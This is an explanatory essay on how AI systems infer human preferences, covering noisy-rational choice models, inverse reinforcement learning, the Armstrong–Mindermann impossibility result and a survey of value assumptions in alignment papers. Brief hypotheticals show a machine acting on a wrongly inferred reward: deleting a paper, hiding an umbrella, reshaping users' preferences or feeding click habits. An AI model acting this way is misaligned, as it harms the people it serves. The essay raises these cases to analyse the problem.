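Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and sometimes a worse one. The chance of an action rises exponentially with its worth:

chance of A = exp(β × worth of A) ÷ [exp(β × worth of A) + exp(β × worth of B)]

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option that is better for her. Suppose taking the train is worth 3 to a commuter and the bus is worth 1.

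| β | exp(β × 3) for the train | exp(β × 1) for the bus | Chance of taking the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 2 | 403 | 7.4 | 98% |

With β at zero she might as well toss a coin, and with a very large β she practically always takes the train.

To infer a reward function, a program assigns each feature of a route a trial reward, positive or negative, uses this model to predict drivers' trips, and compares the predictions with the real trips. If real drivers average 30 minutes on motorways and the model predicts 20, the program raises the reward for motorways and tries again. Developers use the same formula to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program finds scores that would make their choices likely, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

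However, the commuter's behaviour is not enough to infer both her preferences and her reliability. If she takes the train 73% of the time, she may strongly prefer it but choose unreliably (the train is better by 2 and β is 0.5), or slightly prefer it and choose more reliably (the train is better by 0.5 and β is 2).

A good fit also doesn't show that she is noisily rational. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and the reward it implies need not be the agent's own. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial way to produce such a reward by giving each action the logarithm of the fraction of the time the person takes it. The train gets log(0.73) = −0.31 and the bus gets log(0.27) = −1.31. These rewards reproduce her choices perfectly but don't explain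 them.

Observing a person in different environments can remove some of the ambiguity. A woman who walks through a park to her office each morning may love the park or only want to get to work. If her office moves and she still goes through the park, the first explanation becomes more likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if an agent is noisily rational and keeps the same reward, observing it in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify that reward, except for a constant added to every reward value.

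The result assumes that errors are random, but people's errors are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. People generally underestimate how long tasks take, but a noisily rational model cannot represent this bias. A model that assumes the wrong bias can be worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and a machine trying to help him might then delete the paper so that he could write it again.

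### Separating what people want from how badly they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation alone can determine a person's reward function. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly those actions.

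Suppose Rosa always takes an umbrella when it is raining and always leaves it at home when it is dry. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Weather and action | Reward function R | Reward function −R |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, takes the umbrella | +1 | −1 |
| Rain, leaves it | −1 | +1 |
| Dry, takes the umbrella | −1 | +1 |
| Dry, leaves it | +1 | −1 |

If Rosa's reward function R gives staying dry a higher number than getting wet, and she plans perfectly, she stays dry. She also stays dry if her reward function is −R and she plans perversely, picking the action with the lower number. Or she might have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. Asking her does not help, because speaking is another action, and a perverse Rosa who wants to get wet would say that she likes to be dry.

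The difference matters when a competent machine tries to help her. If it acts on the perverse explanation, it will hide her umbrella whenever it rains. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function it cannot rule out.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Turning the sensible explanation of Rosa into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

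The empty explanations do even better. Any planner and reward function that fit Rosa must together contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than a bare description of it. "She has no preferences and does this" adds almost nothing to that description, while a realistic account of a person has to add a great deal. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to specify its size for each. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. The claim that the realistic explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, though a convincing one.

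Everyone can see that Rosa wants to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come purely from observation. They call such assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

If we assume that people are roughly reasonable, we can easily dismiss the perverse Rosa, but we still can't tell what a smoker wants when he has tried to quit four times. It is plausible that he wants to smoke and occasionally feels guilty, and also plausible that he wants to stop and keeps failing.

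### Assumptions and other evidence

Shah and colleagues tried to get around the result with weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the program already knows her reward in some tasks, so that it can learn her biases there and allow for them elsewhere. In tests on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned the biases planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. They concluded that, for now, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

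Sometimes an observer can be confident about a person's reward and use behaviour to infer other things, such as the person's beliefs. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust cite, economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games. The economists then used where the players aimed their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. This works because the rules of tennis define winning, but it would be harder to do for friendship, where no rules define success.

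Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. She calls, so the cards decide who gets the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may love Bob, believe he has the winning hand and want him to win. These two Alices have exactly opposite rewards, and both are rational. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's confidence, the first explanation would fit better. But the observer would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards. Measuring dopamine would raise a similar difficulty, because treating the signal as evidence of what Alice wants assumes that people want what their brains reward.

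In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend a more principled model of error called resource rationality. It treats many mistakes as the result of using limited time and memory sensibly. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine that assumes this can infer a person's goal from a failed plan, and it can give more weight to choices the person made after long thought. It also has a reason to reject the perverse Rosa, since nobody saves effort by carefully working out the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted a related idea, that biases might be rational in the environments where people evolved, because it assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Resource rationality does not need that assumption. But it would not settle whether the smoker wants to stop, because limited time and memory could explain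 why he keeps smoking either way.

A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person risks going for the one she wants more. People may also be learning what they like. Someone who orders a different dish every week may be looking for a favourite rather than enjoying variety. Earlier methods assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption.

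All these methods add information that the behaviour does not contain. People also rely on such information to understand each other, so this is no reason to give up on the methods. But it means that the machine's designers have to decide what counts as a mistake, and with the smoker that is partly a judgement about what is good for him.

### Which human state the machine should learn

Suppose a machine could infer everything about a person's mind. It would still need to know which part to serve. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), points out that people value things in several ways, and he distinguishes four kinds of state that a machine might learn. They can conflict, as in the case of a woman who buys cake most afternoons and wishes she didn't:

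| Kind of state | In her case | What a machine that served it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | She buys cake | Order cake |
| Desires and judgements about what is good | She thinks she should eat less sugar | Stop ordering it |
| Values stored in the brain through learning | Past visits have given the bakery a high value | Take her there, even after it stops selling cake |
| Inborn reward function | Sweetness counts as good | Find the sweetest food available |

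Butlin proposes that if a person's life scored highly on the chosen measure, it should be a good life for her. He applies this test using a list of things that philosophers often count as good in themselves, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

The inborn reward function does better on this test than one might expect. A life full of inborn reward would include food, company and little pain. It would also include knowledge and achievement if making progress in learning is rewarding, as some researchers on curiosity believe.

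Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. If reward is a signal inside the brain, an electrode could produce very high reward without any friendship or achievement. The brain may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, in which case there is no single function to find. We cannot tell from behaviour which of the four states matters most, because the question is about the woman's interests. Even her judgement about sugar could be a poor guide to her interests, for instance if she has an eating disorder.

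### Preferences without reasons

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers what people prefer but not why. In his example, a machine may infer from Miriam's flu vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu, and a list of numbers for each outcome cannot express that connection.

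He proposes calculating the value of an outcome from its intrinsic worth and from the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

value = intrinsic worth + (expected value if it happens − expected value if it does not)

Suppose catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, her chance of catching it is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, and the sting of the needle is worth −1. The vaccine reduces her expected loss from flu from 10 to 4, so its value is −1 + 6 = 5. If she learns that she is already immune, the benefit of 6 disappears and the value falls to −1. A machine that had recorded only that vaccination is worth 5 to her would still book her vaccination appointments.

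Knowing why people value things also helps a machine predict values they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. A machine that had to observe a reaction to every danger would learn about some dangers too late.

This is a good criticism of common practice, but not of the whole method. The machine can assign the reward to staying healthy and treat the vaccination as a means if its model of the world includes the flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that model-based reinforcement learning has the tools for this. The machine might still need data on what Miriam does when she is immune to distinguish the two explanations. His formula also covers only one kind of reason, that one thing leads to another. Taylor's soldier, who stays at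 his post because running away would be cowardly, does not see courage as a way of getting something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address reasons like the soldier's. They argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health, and divide a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The first stage can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, she has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advances that goal. An observer who sees only the final decision learns little about the first two stages.

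Some critics accept reward functions for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality and a single score works well enough. They object to using a reward function as the target for a general assistant that helps someone for years, because the person's preferences will change over that time. Some changes come from learning and others from addiction or pressure, and a machine designed only to satisfy preferences might do so most easily by changing them.

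Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role. In their view, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer when the user can't rank the options, and refuses to help the user harm other people. They think developers already train chatbots roughly in this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about a standard for good answers.

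An account based on the norms of an assistant's role describes the training of chatbots better than a user's reward function does, and it gives a clear reason to refuse harmful requests. But somebody has to write those norms, and a company could define a good assistant as one that keeps users subscribed. Societies, too, have often assigned people roles with unjust norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, which is fair but very hard to organise. An assistant must also find out what each user wants, so it still needs a way to infer preferences from behaviour that includes mistakes.

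### What alignment papers assume about values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the preference-based approach is. They started with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and dealt with value alignment. Discarding those that used the term only in passing left 94. Two of the co-authors answered a list of questions about each paper, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as fixed.

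The table gives some of their results, along with how often two readers gave the same answer. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
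| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 figures they list average about 70%. Even the higher figures can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If two readers each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers and "definition" for the rest, they would agree about 67% of the time, so 75% agreement is only modestly better than chance. The finding about preferences is more reliable. We can learn very little from the finding about static values, since readers disagreed on almost half of the papers. Smart and colleagues discussed many disagreements but did not resolve all of them, and they say they are not claiming to have developed an objective survey.

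The choice of starting papers probably raised some of the percentages, because papers that cite them are likely to use preferences and to maximise a score. One of the four is "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", and the other three also train models on people's comparisons. The survey is good evidence about this influential line of research, but weaker evidence about the whole field.

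Smart and colleagues go further and write that anyone who adopts this framework is necessarily committed to beliefs about human values, including that they are individual, rational, static and reducible to one thing. This does not follow. Engineers at Google Maps can predict which road drivers will take without believing that drivers calculate anything. A utility function can give weight to other people's welfare, and combining several values in one function does not imply that they are all the same.

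Even the noisily rational formula has more than one interpretation. Many AI researchers treat the noise as human error. Economists usually assume the commuter makes no mistakes and takes the bus on some days for reasons they cannot see, such as a heavy bag. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, points out that two methods can produce the same behaviour while giving "reward" different meanings. Using the formula therefore does not commit an author to a view of human nature. One of the four starting papers, which describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, states that the method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

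Smart and colleagues are closer to the truth about what happens when a machine acts on an inferred reward function. Suppose a company infers a score from users' clicks and trains an assistant to maximise it. The assistant will favour whatever scores higher, even in situations nobody has checked, regardless of what its engineers believe about people. If users were clicking out of habit, the assistant will learn to encourage that habit.
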